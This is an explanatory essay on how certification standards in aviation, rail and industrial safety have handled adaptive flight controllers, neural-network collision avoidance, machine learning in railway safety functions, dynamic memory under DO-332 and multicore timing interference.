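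Traverse and colleagues reported in 2006 that Airbus's fly-by-wire fleet had flown more than 40 million hours, with satisfactory results. Even if the flight controls had caused no catastrophe, those hours would only show, at 95% confidence, a rate below about one catastrophic failure per 13 million hours. That limit is far higher than one per billion hours, so the safety case still depended on the architecture and the development process.

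*(Careful) Disruption for Safety* (Traverse, 2026) names software in critical functions and limits on the pilot's authority as two disruptive features of the A320. The talk also credits a proven architecture and early tests with pilots, on Concorde in 1978 and an A300 in 1983 and 1985. The special conditions therefore covered technology that Airbus had been flying for years.

### A control law that changed in flight

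Engineers settled the A320's control laws before the airplane carried passengers. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System instead adjusted its control law during flight, to help a pilot when damage or a jammed control surface kept the airplane from responding as its designers expected. Test flights of the learning controller began in early 2006 on a heavily modified F-15.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes how the system worked. When the pilot moved the stick, a reference model calculated how an airplane with good handling would respond. The controller used a simplified model of the F-15's aerodynamics to work out which surface movements would produce that response, and a conventional feedback loop corrected the remaining error. Three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw,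 then added further corrections.

Each network was a weighted sum of between six and ten inputs, such as the commanded pitch acceleration and the current error. The learning rule changed each weight 80 times a second, in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. If the learning gain is 0.1, the error is 2 and the input is 1, the weight moves by 0.1 × 2 × 1 × 0.0125 = 0.0025 in one step, or 0.2 in a second, less a damping term that limits its growth. The weights settle when the error becomes small.

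NASA limited the size of the networks' weights and ran safety monitors on a separate, flight-critical processor. It also gave the networks dead zones, ranges of error too small to trigger learning, so that they would not keep adapting when the airplane was working normally.

To test the system, NASA froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. Pulling the stick then produced half the expected pitching force and a large unwanted roll. Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and scored the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

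The results were mixed. Pitch control generally improved, and in one case the unwanted roll fell by about 30%. But NASA froze the stabilator in three positions, and in two of them one pilot experienced side-to-side oscillations with the network on. The pilot rated roll control 7 in both, worse than the 4 and 3 the same pilot had given the damaged airplane without the network. In the third position, the pilot rated roll control 4 and experienced no oscillation, although the three failures should have felt almost identical.

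Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to a weight in the pitch network that fed roll commands into pitch. A larger weight in the roll network could have cancelled the effect, but that weight had stopped growing. The roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the airplane was oscillating, so the network did not learn from them. A smaller dead zone would have helped, but it might have made the system too sensitive.

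In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues set out to correct another flaw in the first design. One of the network's inputs included the feedback loop's correction, which usually had the same sign as the error driving the learning, so the weight tended to grow in one direction. Delays of four or five computing steps could turn this into an oscillation, which increased the error and made the weight grow even faster.

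The redesign removed that input, simplified the dead zones, slowed learning during large manoeuvres and let unused weights decay. With the stabilator jammed at neutral, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without a network, 5 with the first version and 3 with the second. The largest roll-rate error in a banking manoeuvre fell from about 14 degrees a second to 7. Burken and colleagues cautioned that a definitive rating would need more data, but the redesign clearly solved some of the problems.

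These flights also showed the limits of the stability proof, which guaranteed that the controller's errors and weights would remain bounded. A bounded error can still oscillate in a way that makes the airplane hard to fly.

### Why the learning controller was not certified

Jacklin (2008), at NASA, wrote in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that the FAA had not yet certified any adaptive flight-control system for use in national airspace. Jacklin did not find a ban, and judged that 19 of 25 topics in DO-178B were no more of a problem for adaptive software than for any other software. The six harder topics included defining the requirements, planning the verification and writing the test cases.

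Some developers argued that adaptive software could satisfy every item with existing methods. Jacklin replied that a company could write the documents, but DO-178B gave no measure of whether their contents were good enough. The FAA and the engineers it designates had to decide that without an earlier approval to compare with. The evidence requirement was unmeetable, or at least nobody yet knew how to meet it.

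Airliners already used a limited form of adaptation called gain scheduling. Engineers calculate and store settings for many combinations of speed, altitude and configuration, and the computer selects the right set in flight. Engineers can test each set at the flight condition it is meant for. Gain scheduling does not work for damage, because nobody can list every way an airplane might break.

Control software that learns in flight also has a problem that ordinary control software does not, because it needs errors to learn from and a good controller removes them. Engineers can keep it learning by adding small disturbances, which makes the control slightly worse, or they can switch learning off when the errors are small. Jacklin thought such fixes were hard to verify analytically. The risk was also high, because software able to rescue a damaged airplane could make an undamaged one unflyable.

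*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, found that adaptive systems conflict with safety assurance, which assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. The F-15 network's final weights depended partly on what happened after the failure, including how the pilot moved the stick, so testers could not examine the exact controller that a future pilot would use.

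Wilkinson and colleagues assessed an example controller against the objectives of DO-178C and concluded that the results would differ between types of adaptive system. They recommended starting with safety requirements for the whole system before turning to the software objectives. Rushby had gone further in *Certifying for the Unexpected*, arguing that it was unproductive to treat a neural network as just another way to implement software and then apply DO-178B to it.

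Adaptive systems had meanwhile been used in industrial plants and missile guidance, but Wilkinson and colleagues reported none in civil aviation. In January 2018, Nguyen's *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* still listed certification gaps. Current European drafts on machine learning exclude learning in flight.

### ACAS X: from a decision problem to a table

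By then the FAA was sponsoring another system whose behaviour came from an algorithm, ACAS X. It was the successor to TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote and tuned the rules for TCAS II by hand, but for ACAS X they defined a good outcome and had a computer work out the advice. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

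They modelled the problem as a Markov decision process, in which outcomes are uncertain and the future depends only on the present state and the action taken. For vertical advice, the state is the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's climb rates, the time until they come close horizontally, and the advice already in force. The actions are the possible instructions, including none. Transition probabilities describe what may happen in the next second, given that pilots respond after varying delays and the other aircraft may manoeuvre. The designers assign a very high penalty to a near collision and much smaller ones to alerting the pilot or reversing an instruction.

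Dynamic programming solves the problem backwards from the moment of closest approach. If V(s) is the lowest expected future cost from state s, the computer calculates

V(s) = the minimum over actions a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)],

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′.

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10. Two aircraft are close together at the last decision point, and the chance of a near collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.05% with one. Doing nothing has an expected penalty of 50, while alerting has one of 10 + 5 = 15, so the system should alert. If the aircraft are further apart and the risk without an alert is 0.01%, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 1, so the system should not alert.

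One step earlier, the aircraft have a 30% chance of reaching the first situation and a 70% chance of reaching the second. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 1 = 5.2. An immediate alert would have a penalty of at least 10, so the system should wait. In this way, the method can avoid unnecessary alerts without a hand-written rule for each case.

The computer repeats the calculation over a grid of states and stores the cost of every action in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current state, interpolates between nearby entries and chooses the action with the lowest cost. It does not learn, and the table stays the same until the developers issue a new one.

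The developers tested the logic on large numbers of encounters simulated from a statistical model of recorded US radar tracks. They found that it could reduce the risk of collision compared with TCAS II while alerting pilots less often. The FAA began flight tests in 2013, and RTCA published the standard for the airliner version, DO-385, in 2018.

The logic of ACAS X was fixed before flight, as the assumption that the F-15 controller broke required, so engineers could inspect every entry and test the same version that airlines would use. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin and colleagues worked out mathematically when an instruction is safe and compared the results with an early version of the system. They found cases where its advice conflicted with their theorem, early enough for the developers to act.

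Inspecting a table shows what the system will advise in each state, but the advice is only as good as the probabilities and penalties used to compute it. ACAS X also had advantages besides its fixed logic. It advised a pilot, whereas the F-15 network moved the control surfaces, and its performance could be compared with that of an established predecessor.

### Compressing the table into neural networks

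The drone version, ACAS Xu, also recommends turns. An early version of its table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), trained neural networks to approximate the table's values. The resulting 45 networks together took up less than three megabytes.

Each network covered one combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft would lose vertical separation. Its five inputs were the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Six layers of 50 units produced five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right. Once trained, the networks were as fixed as the table, but an engineer could no longer look up an entry to see what the system would do. The inputs varied continuously, so tests could cover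 only a sample of their values.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to supply proofs in *Reluplex* (2017). Each unit in the networks has two modes: it outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once every unit's mode is known, the whole network is a set of linear equations, but 300 units have 2^300 combinations of modes, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, and splits a unit into its two modes only when it has to. It searches a given range of inputs for a case that violates a stated property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout that range.

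Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove, for all 42 networks they tested, that the system would not recommend "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within specified ranges of distance, angle and speed. Reluplex also proved a property about the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and slow. That proof covered 41 of 45 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Katz and colleagues tested six more properties on one network each. Reluplex proved four, ran out of time on one and showed that one was false by finding an input for which the network gave the wrong advice.

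These proofs covered individual decisions, so they did not show that a series of decisions would keep two aircraft apart. They also did not show that the networks matched the table everywhere, and they covered only properties that engineers had thought of. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on a computer that rounds numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find inputs that violated supposedly verified properties of image classifiers.

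Researchers have since dealt with some of these limits. The ACAS Xu properties became a standard benchmark, and newer programs solve most of them in seconds or minutes. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calculated every way an encounter could unfold under a network's advice. The researchers proved that simplified systems modelled on ACAS X would avoid near collisions as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within assumed bounds. When they relaxed the bounds, unsafe encounters became possible.

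In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues proposed keeping part of the table. Their design uses the networks wherever a verification tool can show that their advice agrees with the table, and uses the stored entries everywhere else. This saves less memory than replacing the whole table, but the networks no longer have to be right for every input.

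## 1998–2026: industrial and rail standards advise against artificial intelligence

NASA's learning controller lacked convincing evidence, but no rule mentioned its technique. IEC 61508, the general safety standard for industrial electronics and software, does mention artificial intelligence. Its software part, which dates from 1998, rates techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). The table on software architecture rates "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

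The rating's full wording is "positively not recommended". Like any adverse recommendation, it allows justified exceptions, even at SIL 4. Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended* describes the same allowance for exceptions in the hardware part of the standard.

### What "fault correction" meant

Part 7 of IEC 61508 describes each technique in the tables. India adopted Part 7 as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009). The clause on artificial intelligence concerns a program that monitors a running system, forecasts faults from trends and corrects them. For example, it might detect rising pressure in a tank, diagnose a stuck valve and open another one.

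The clause cites a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which apply rules written by people. It calls for developers to derive the rules from the specifications and check the rules against them, and it describes such support as potentially "very efficient". For the negative rating, it refers to the software table and to a warning about error-correcting codes. A safety system should normally discard faulty data instead of repairing it, because a code can properly correct only some errors. A wrong repair may turn an obviously corrupted message into a believable false one.

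The next line of the table covers dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system reassigns its work to whatever hardware is still running after a failure. In a draft of the standard, IEC (1997) worked through an example of a SIL 3 system with more than 30,000 lines of new code. It marked both artificial intelligence and dynamic reconfiguration "not recommended" and used neither. The concern was probably that engineers can no longer be sure what a system will do once it has rearranged itself after a fault.

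Read literally, the entry does not apply to a neural network trained in advance to recognise railway signals, because the network corrects no faults and its weights do not change in service.

### How the entry came to cover machine learning

Many engineers read the line as if it stopped after "artificial intelligence". *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an early 2018 blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, said that the standard did not recommend AI above SIL 1, and applied this to deep learning. Its objections were complexity and nondeterminism, but Part 7's clause on AI mentions neither, and a network with fixed weights can be deterministic.

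The following year, Erskine and Milburn's *Digital Train Control* (2019) gave a railway safety conference the same account of the rating, again without the words "fault correction", and concluded that the standards needed to catch up with technology. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, used stronger language. It remarks, without naming them, that some international standards "explicitly" forbid the use of AI. Its review of IEC 61508 lists the entry under its full name and notes only that it is under review.

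The misreading probably mattered less in practice than one might expect, because a developer who argued successfully that the entry did not apply would still have to meet the rest of the standard. IEC 61508 expects engineers to trace requirements into the software and analyse its structure. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that the standard's techniques do not handle software whose internal workings resist analysis, and that statistical evidence remains controversial as a substitute. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, similarly describes a gap between AI methods and those that conventional standards recommend, which developers will have to close with "alternative safety arguments". Deleting the recommendation against AI would still have left developers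 with an evidence requirement that nobody knew how to meet.

### The rail standards and the 2026 draft

The 2001 and 2011 editions of EN 50128, the European railway software standard, listed artificial intelligence as a means of fault correction, as IEC 61508 did. EN 50716, which replaced it in 2023, broadened the entry in its architecture table to "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The railway standard now explicitly covers uses beyond fault correction, which the earlier entry covered only on a broad reading.

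Engineers were unsure whether the new entry covered only the software that runs on a train or beside the track, or also the tools they used to write and test that software. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, drafted an amendment to clear this up. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces much of the draft.

The amendment would limit the table to the architecture of functions that run in service, so it would not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. The AI entry would therefore not cover an engineer's use of a language model to help write code for a signalling system, because colleagues can review and test the code like any other. Separate rules for tools would still apply. For example, if a cloud-based tool relies on a model that keeps changing, the developer should record the version and consider keeping a local copy so that others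 can reproduce the work later.

For machine learning inside a safety function, the draft offers explanation but no easier route. It lists four problems that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving:

- The training data may leave out situations that occur in practice.
- Nobody can tell how much of the trained software's behaviour the tests have covered, because its structure is not open to analysis.
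- The network may have learned something other than the intended function.
- It may rely on correlations without causes, and an attacker may be able to fool it with small changes to the input.

EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026) explains that the committee did not change the technical requirements because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical systems were still immature. The committee did, however, want to encourage uses outside safety functions, where the table makes no recommendation for or against AI. CENELEC sent the draft to its members on 3 April 2026 and asked for comments by 26 June. The iTeh Standards catalogue lists the draft as unpublished, with publication expected in April 2027.

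### A network proposes and a controller checks

IEC 61508 also listed a possible workaround, the "safety bag", a few lines above artificial intelligence in its table. A safety bag is an independent computer that monitors the main one and prevents it from putting the system into an unsafe state. It has its own specification and only has to ensure that the main computer's actions are safe, which is easier than ensuring that they are correct. In the SIL 3 example from 1997, the rating for safety bags was "recommended".

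A French software company, CLEARSY, applied the idea to machine learning in a study for the International Union of Railways. The task was to work out from camera images how far the track ahead of a train is clear. Henon (2025) presented the study in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* at a congress in Beijing, and credited the approach to work on self-driving cars by Daniel Jackson and colleagues at MIT.

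A neural network looks at the image from one camera and proposes a path along the track. A controller without any machine learning then looks for the edges of rails in the image from a second camera, but only along the lines the network proposed, so it does not have to find the track itself. It checks that the two rails are parallel and 1,435 millimetres apart, and that the curves and slopes are possible for a railway. If every check passes, it calculates the distance to the end of the path. Otherwise it reports a clear distance of zero.

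The distance follows from the geometry of a simple camera. Rails 1.435 metres apart at a distance of Z metres appear f × 1.435 / Z pixels apart in the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, the rails are about 14 pixels apart at 100 metres and 3 pixels apart at 480 metres. The estimate gets much worse with distance. At 480 metres, an error of one pixel means the true distance could be anything from about 360 to 720 metres, and to be safe the controller would have to report 360. A train that brakes at one metre per second squared from 160 kilometres an hour needs about 990 metres to stop, so this camera would not be enough. Henon acknowledges that accuracy is poor at long range and says that a real system would combine several kinds of sensor.

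The safety requirement is that the reported distance must always be shorter than the actual clear distance. The developers split this requirement into smaller claims, none of them about the network, that they can try to establish separately: a path that passes the checks is clear track, the formulas are right, the code implements them correctly, and the hardware executes the code reliably.

CLEARSY trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulator game, and it was about 90% accurate, which is far too low for a safety function on its own. With a correct controller, a bad proposal from the network should only make the train stop or slow down unnecessarily. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) therefore states that safety relies solely on the controller. The company has built a proof of concept but has no product.

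### What the controller can miss

The first of those claims, Henon's argument that only a clear track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart, is the weak one, because a person can stand between the rails without hiding either of them from the camera. If the camera is 3 metres above the rails and a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands midway between them, 50 metres ahead, the person hides the ground behind them up to a distance of 50 × 3 / (3 − 1.7), or about 115 metres. At that distance the hidden strip is 0.5 × 115 / 50 = 1.15 metres wide, which is narrower than the track. Both rails therefore remain visible, and a controller that checked only the rails would accept the path.

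A train is also about twice as wide as the track, so it can hit something standing beside the rails. The developers could make the controller check the ground between and beside the rails, but it would then have to classify a dark patch as a shadow, a clump of weeds or a child, which is the kind of problem that made the network attractive.

Henon says the method works best for problems whose answers are easier to verify than to find. When a network reports a track, it can also output the position of the rails, which a simple program can check. A report that there is no obstacle includes no such evidence, so the controller can confirm it only by searching the scene itself.

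The same difficulty arises when the checker is a person. The French railway safety authority, EPSF, considered a system that looks for cracks in rails and suggests maintenance. A person can inspect a crack that the system reports, but has no reason to look where it reports nothing. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, 2024) sets out this and other concerns on the authority's behalf.

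### What railway authorities have accepted

Driverless metros that used no machine learning opened in Kobe and Lille in the 1980s, and authorities accepted them. Such lines keep people and vehicles off the track and have equipment along the route that communicates with the trains. On an open railway, a driver also has to deal with trespassers, animals, fires, floods and level crossings. Erskine and Milburn note that the British manual for train drivers runs to 948 pages.

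The most impressive approval Erskine and Milburn describe is for Rio Tinto's AutoHaul, which runs driverless iron-ore trains through a remote part of Western Australia on tracks that are not sealed off. The Australian regulator was satisfied with its safety case. AutoHaul shows that an authority will accept an unattended train on an open line if few people are nearby. It is not evidence about machine learning, because Erskine and Milburn do not report any learned component in it. They also say the project did not solve every problem of watching the track ahead.

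Europe's large operators had more ambitious plans. In 2019 the French national railway, SNCF, aimed to run semi-autonomous trains by 2023 and fully autonomous ones by 2025. These trains would use existing tracks and have to read signals designed for human eyes. In 2024, EPSF was still listing the questions it needed answered before it could authorise such a train. Boucault and colleagues report no approval of a learned safety function.

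EPSF did not cite the "not recommended" rating as the obstacle. It authorises only whole vehicles and fixed installations, so it would never approve a neural network by itself. The accuracy a network needs therefore depends on what the train does with its output. In one of the authority's examples, a network classifies what lies ahead as nothing, a human, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for anything solid, but for smoke it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed because of the risk of fire. An overall accuracy figure would count each mistake as one error, even though mistaking a tree for a rock makes no difference and mistaking a person for smoke could be fatal.

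The authority sets four requirements. The applicant must demonstrate a level of accuracy within a stated area of use, which may specify the speed, light and weather. Somebody must monitor whether the accuracy lasts, since a tinted windscreen or a new type of signal housing could reduce it. After an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the system did. The people who work with the system must have the skills and tools to question its output.

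Boucault and colleagues think a formal proof of accuracy is unlikely for now, so the case would have to be partly statistical. They don't say how many tests would be enough, but IEC 61508's guidance on reusing ordinary software modules suggests the scale. To show with 99.9% confidence that a module fails less than once in 100,000 uses, a developer needs about 690,000 runs without a failure. Those runs also have to resemble the conditions the module will meet in service. For a camera on an open railway, this second requirement is the harder one to meet, because hundreds of thousands of images of sunny track are little evidence of how the system will perform in fog.

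EPSF also asked whether it is necessary, and sufficient, to freeze learning before a system enters service. Freezing would make it much easier to reproduce an accident, provided the train also recorded its sensor data. But every improvement to the network might then need a new approval.

### TR 5469 and its critics

TR 5469 is an attempt to replace the single rating for AI with a classification. Under the full text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted as *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), developers first identify which of six usage levels describes how a system uses AI.

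| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A network that decides when a train must brake |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network that helps diagnose faults in the braking computer |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that helps write the braking software |
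| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that helps write a display for the driver |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network that affects how often the safety system has to step in |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A passenger information service on an isolated computer |

Developers then assign the technology to a class. In Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In Class II they are not, but developers can identify additional methods that make up for what the standards lack. For Class III, nobody yet knows suitable methods. Parts of one product can fall into different classes. The program libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary code and belong in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

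The level and class together determine which requirements apply. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class. At the other levels, Class I technology follows existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no accepted method. CLEARSY's network arguably belongs at level C, because it affects how often the controller has to reject a path but the safety argument does not depend on it. Without the controller, the same network would be at level A1. This scheme is more useful than a rating that treats every kind of AI alike, but deciding whether a particular model is in Class II or Class III is difficult and still a matter of judgement.

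Ladkin doubts that TR 5469's description of AI is general enough. The report describes an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that consults it, for instance to make a prediction. On this view, the algorithm resembles a software library, and engineers can often check it with conventional methods. Ladkin contrasts this with adaptive flight control of the kind NASA tested on the F-15. In that system, the network was part of the controller that sent commands to the control surfaces. It did not consult a separate store of knowledge, and a wrong command could directly cause harm.

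Part of this objection depends on a narrow reading. Ladkin calls the difference between a prediction and a command irreconcilable but concedes that the report gives prediction only as an example of an output. The point about where the danger lies is stronger, because the report's table allows learning during operation only at level D, where the AI cannot affect safety, and so provides no route for a controller that learns in flight. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety standards, had been more favourable, finding that the draft already provided "a wealth of information". The two assessments are compatible, since a guide can be helpful for trained image recognition and still leave out adaptive control.

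TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives guidance but sets no requirements, so no company can claim to comply with it. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, that would turn the guidance into requirements. The review of the AI entry in IEC 61508 is meant to follow the work of the same ISO and IEC experts. The published edition of the standard's software part is still IEC (2010), which kept the line about fault correction.

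## 2004–2024: aviation sets objectives for dynamic memory and multicore processors

IEC 61508 gives a technique one rating at each integrity level, whatever the developer has done to make it safe. Aviation committees instead listed what could go wrong with two distrusted techniques, dynamic memory and later multicore processors, and asked developers for evidence on each point.

### From object-oriented programming to DO-332

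Most of the pressure to allow dynamic memory came from object-oriented programming. Programs in this style usually create objects, which bundle data with code, when they need them and discard them afterwards, so they must claim and release memory while running.

The style dates from about 1966 and dominated software engineering by the early 2000s, but developers had not used it widely in critical avionics. In May 2003 a consortium made up mainly of Boeing and its major suppliers explained why in the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute's *Guide to the Certification of Systems with Embedded Object-Oriented Software*. Neither DO-178B nor the FAA had explicit guidelines for object-oriented software, so each project had to make its own case to the agency and might fail. The companies wanted to change this because verification and certification typically made up at least half the cost of developing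 and deploying a system, and they could reuse tests if they could reuse the objects.

The guide sorted object-oriented features into the same three categories as the ISO guide for Ada, but it did not cover the heap or garbage collection. The consortium lacked the money to cover everything, and some members had no interest in features they associated mainly with Java.

NASA, Boeing and others had been writing a handbook on object-oriented software in aviation since 2000. Elliott (2011), in *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, a Boeing presentation, describes what happened to it. In 2004 the FAA and EASA both wanted a revision of DO-178B, and a joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee began work the next year. One of its subgroups was supposed to correct and expand the handbook, but the members disagreed so much that they made little progress in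 two years. The committee then brought in new people, who abandoned the handbook and started again. The committee approved their text in Paris on 29 October 2009, but opponents were still attacking it a year later.

RTCA published the text in December 2011 as DO-332, one of three supplements to DO-178C. A supplement adds to or changes the standard's objectives for developers who use a particular technique, so the committee could give guidance on new methods without rewriting the main standard each time. Of the other two, DO-331 covers software that developers design or check with models, and DO-333 covers formal methods, which the first Defence Standard 00-55 had made compulsory. The FAA accepted DO-178C in July 2013, and EASA followed in September. EASA expects anyone who uses object-oriented techniques under DO-178C to apply DO-332.

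### Seven hazards and who has to deal with them

DO-332 names seven hazards of dynamic memory. In *Dynamic Memory Management in Critical Embedded Software*, Comar, Dross and colleagues restate them as conditions for a developer to satisfy. The DO-332 supplement also compares five ways of managing memory. Engineers had argued about three of them since the 1980s: pools, manual use of the heap and garbage collection. The other two are stack allocation, which ties a piece of memory to a function call and frees it when the function ends, and scope allocation, which does the same for a whole region of memory and a section of the program.

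For each method, DO-332 sets out whether the application program or the memory manager has to satisfy each condition.

| What the developer has to show | Pool | Stack | Scope | Manual heap | Garbage collector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each request returns valid memory that nothing else is using | program | program | manager | program | manager |
| Fragmentation does not make a request fail | program | manager | manager | program (difficult) | manager |
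| Discarded memory becomes available again in time | program | manager | manager | program | manager |
| There is enough memory in total | program | program | program | program | program |
| Nothing releases memory that is still in use | program | program | program | program | manager |
| References stay correct if an object moves | not applicable | not applicable | manager | not applicable | manager |
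| Requests and releases finish within a known time | manager | manager | manager | manager | manager |

The division affects the cost of certification, because a developer can verify a memory manager once and use it under many programs, but has to verify each program separately. Garbage collection is the most attractive method by this measure because the programmer only has to ensure that there is enough total memory, although the manager itself becomes complicated.

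Engineers had long considered pools safer than manual heaps, but the table's columns for the two are nearly the same because it shows who has to do the work, not how hard the work is. Slots of equal size prevent fragmentation within a pool, whereas DO-332 marks preventing it on a manual heap as difficult for either the program or the memory manager.

Comar and colleagues compare the methods on a program that receives messages of different lengths and passes each one to other parts of the program without copying it. Stack and scope allocation do not work because the message has to outlast the function that received it. With pools, the developer needs slots of several sizes and has to check that no code uses a message after its slot has been given to another. A manual heap requires the same check and can also become fragmented. A garbage collector reclaims the message's memory automatically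 after the program stops using it.

DO-332 requires developers to verify dynamic memory only at level C and above, according to a paper on memory management by the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2020), a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE. At level D, developers have to describe how the program manages memory but do not have to show that the method is robust.

### A garbage collector that runs to a timetable

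Ordinary garbage collectors start work when a program asks for memory and too little is free, so nobody can predict when a pause will come or how long it will last. Prat, Torens and Lüdtke wanted to run cockpit displays with short programs, or scripts, written in the language Lua. In *Scripting Engine Design Approach for Avionics Systems*, they modified a collector to run at fixed intervals and for a fixed maximum time, like any other scheduled task.

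The developer then has to calculate how often it must run. Let H be the size of the heap, L the most memory the script ever has in use, a the most it can claim in one run, and f the number of runs per second. For a single script, the interval between collections can be at most

T = ((H − L)/2 − a) / (f × a) seconds.

The division by two leaves room for objects that the program discards after a collection has started, because the collector may not recover their memory until the next collection. With a heap of 1,000 KB, at most 400 KB in use, and a script that runs 20 times a second and allocates up to 5 KB each time, the interval is (300 − 5)/100 = 2.95 seconds. If the script allocates up to 10 KB per run, the interval is 1.45 seconds.

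The calculation depends on knowing L and a, the one condition that DO-332 leaves the program to meet. If the script responds to outside data of unpredictable length, the estimate may be wrong and a memory request may fail. The collector then runs outside its schedule, which prevents a crash but probably breaks the timing guarantee.

In the prototype, refreshing the display took 591 microseconds on average, compared with 26 for the same program in C. Users could hardly tell the difference. Prat and colleagues judged certification feasible even at level A but did not attempt it, and their simplified memory pool did not handle fragmentation. They also had to write their own function for releasing memory, because the certified version of VxWorks, their operating system, did not provide one.

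### Limited use after acceptance

Garbage collection remained uncommon in aircraft after DO-332. In 2011, Elliott had described it as still somewhat controversial, and mocked critics who called it too complicated by pretending they had measured its complication at 8.5 when the permitted maximum was 6.6. A shortage of software does not explain the low uptake, because four companies, including IBM and Sun, already had real-time collectors for Java. Comar and colleagues report that real-time Java has seen little adoption and that the cost of certifying the memory manager often rules out garbage collection.

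Comar and colleagues work for companies that sell tools for Ada and Rust, which compete with Java. But aicas, a Java vendor, offers little to contradict them. Its *Avionics Certification Standards* presents DO-332 as making the company's Java system usable in avionics, and notes that aicas' James Hunt co-chaired the drafting group. It names no certified product that uses the system.

Developers also continued to use heap allocation without a garbage collector mostly at start-up. Elliott noted that they used the standard C function for allocating memory but not the one for releasing it. In 2020 the Forum for Aeronautical Software still described the usual practice as fixed pools or allocation at start-up. The new objectives gave developers a way to use dynamic memory more freely, but few seem to have found it worth the effort.

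A newer method may change this. In the languages Rust and SPARK, each piece of memory has one owner at a time. When one part of a program sends a message to another, the sender gives up ownership of the message, and the language's checking tools reject any code in which the sender uses it afterward. These checks happen before the program runs, so it needs no garbage collector.

According to Comar and colleagues, ownership leaves the application with only two of the seven hazards, fragmentation and running out of memory, provided the underlying allocator behaves correctly and has predictable timing. Ownership suits data in lists or trees but not data in which many objects refer to one another. SPARK once excluded all pointers because they could give the same memory several names. Wichmann's committee had expected this kind of change when it decided against a standard subset.

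### How processor cores delay one another

Avionics makers could do without garbage collection, but they could not avoid multicore processors for long. A multicore processor has two or more cores on one chip, each able to run its own program. *Use of Virtual Machines in Avionics Systems and Assurance Concerns* (Andersson, Chaki and de Niz, 2019), a study for the FAA, found that many chip vendors no longer sold single-core processors. Multicore chips also do more work for their size, weight and power than single-core chips. The avionics maker Thales (2024) told engineers that single-core computers had reached their limits and that it now needed to use the extra cores on its existing chips.

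The cores usually share the main memory and the connections to it, and often a cache, which is a small, fast memory for recently used data. If two cores need the memory at the same moment, one has to wait.

Suppose a task does one millisecond of calculation and reads the main memory 10,000 times, with each read taking 100 nanoseconds. It takes two milliseconds when the other cores are idle. If three other cores use the memory constantly and the chip serves all four in turn, each read can take 400 nanoseconds, and the task takes five milliseconds. The other cores may also push the task's data out of the cache. If the task then has to read the main memory 30,000 times, it takes 13 milliseconds and misses a ten-millisecond deadline, even though its code hasn't changed.

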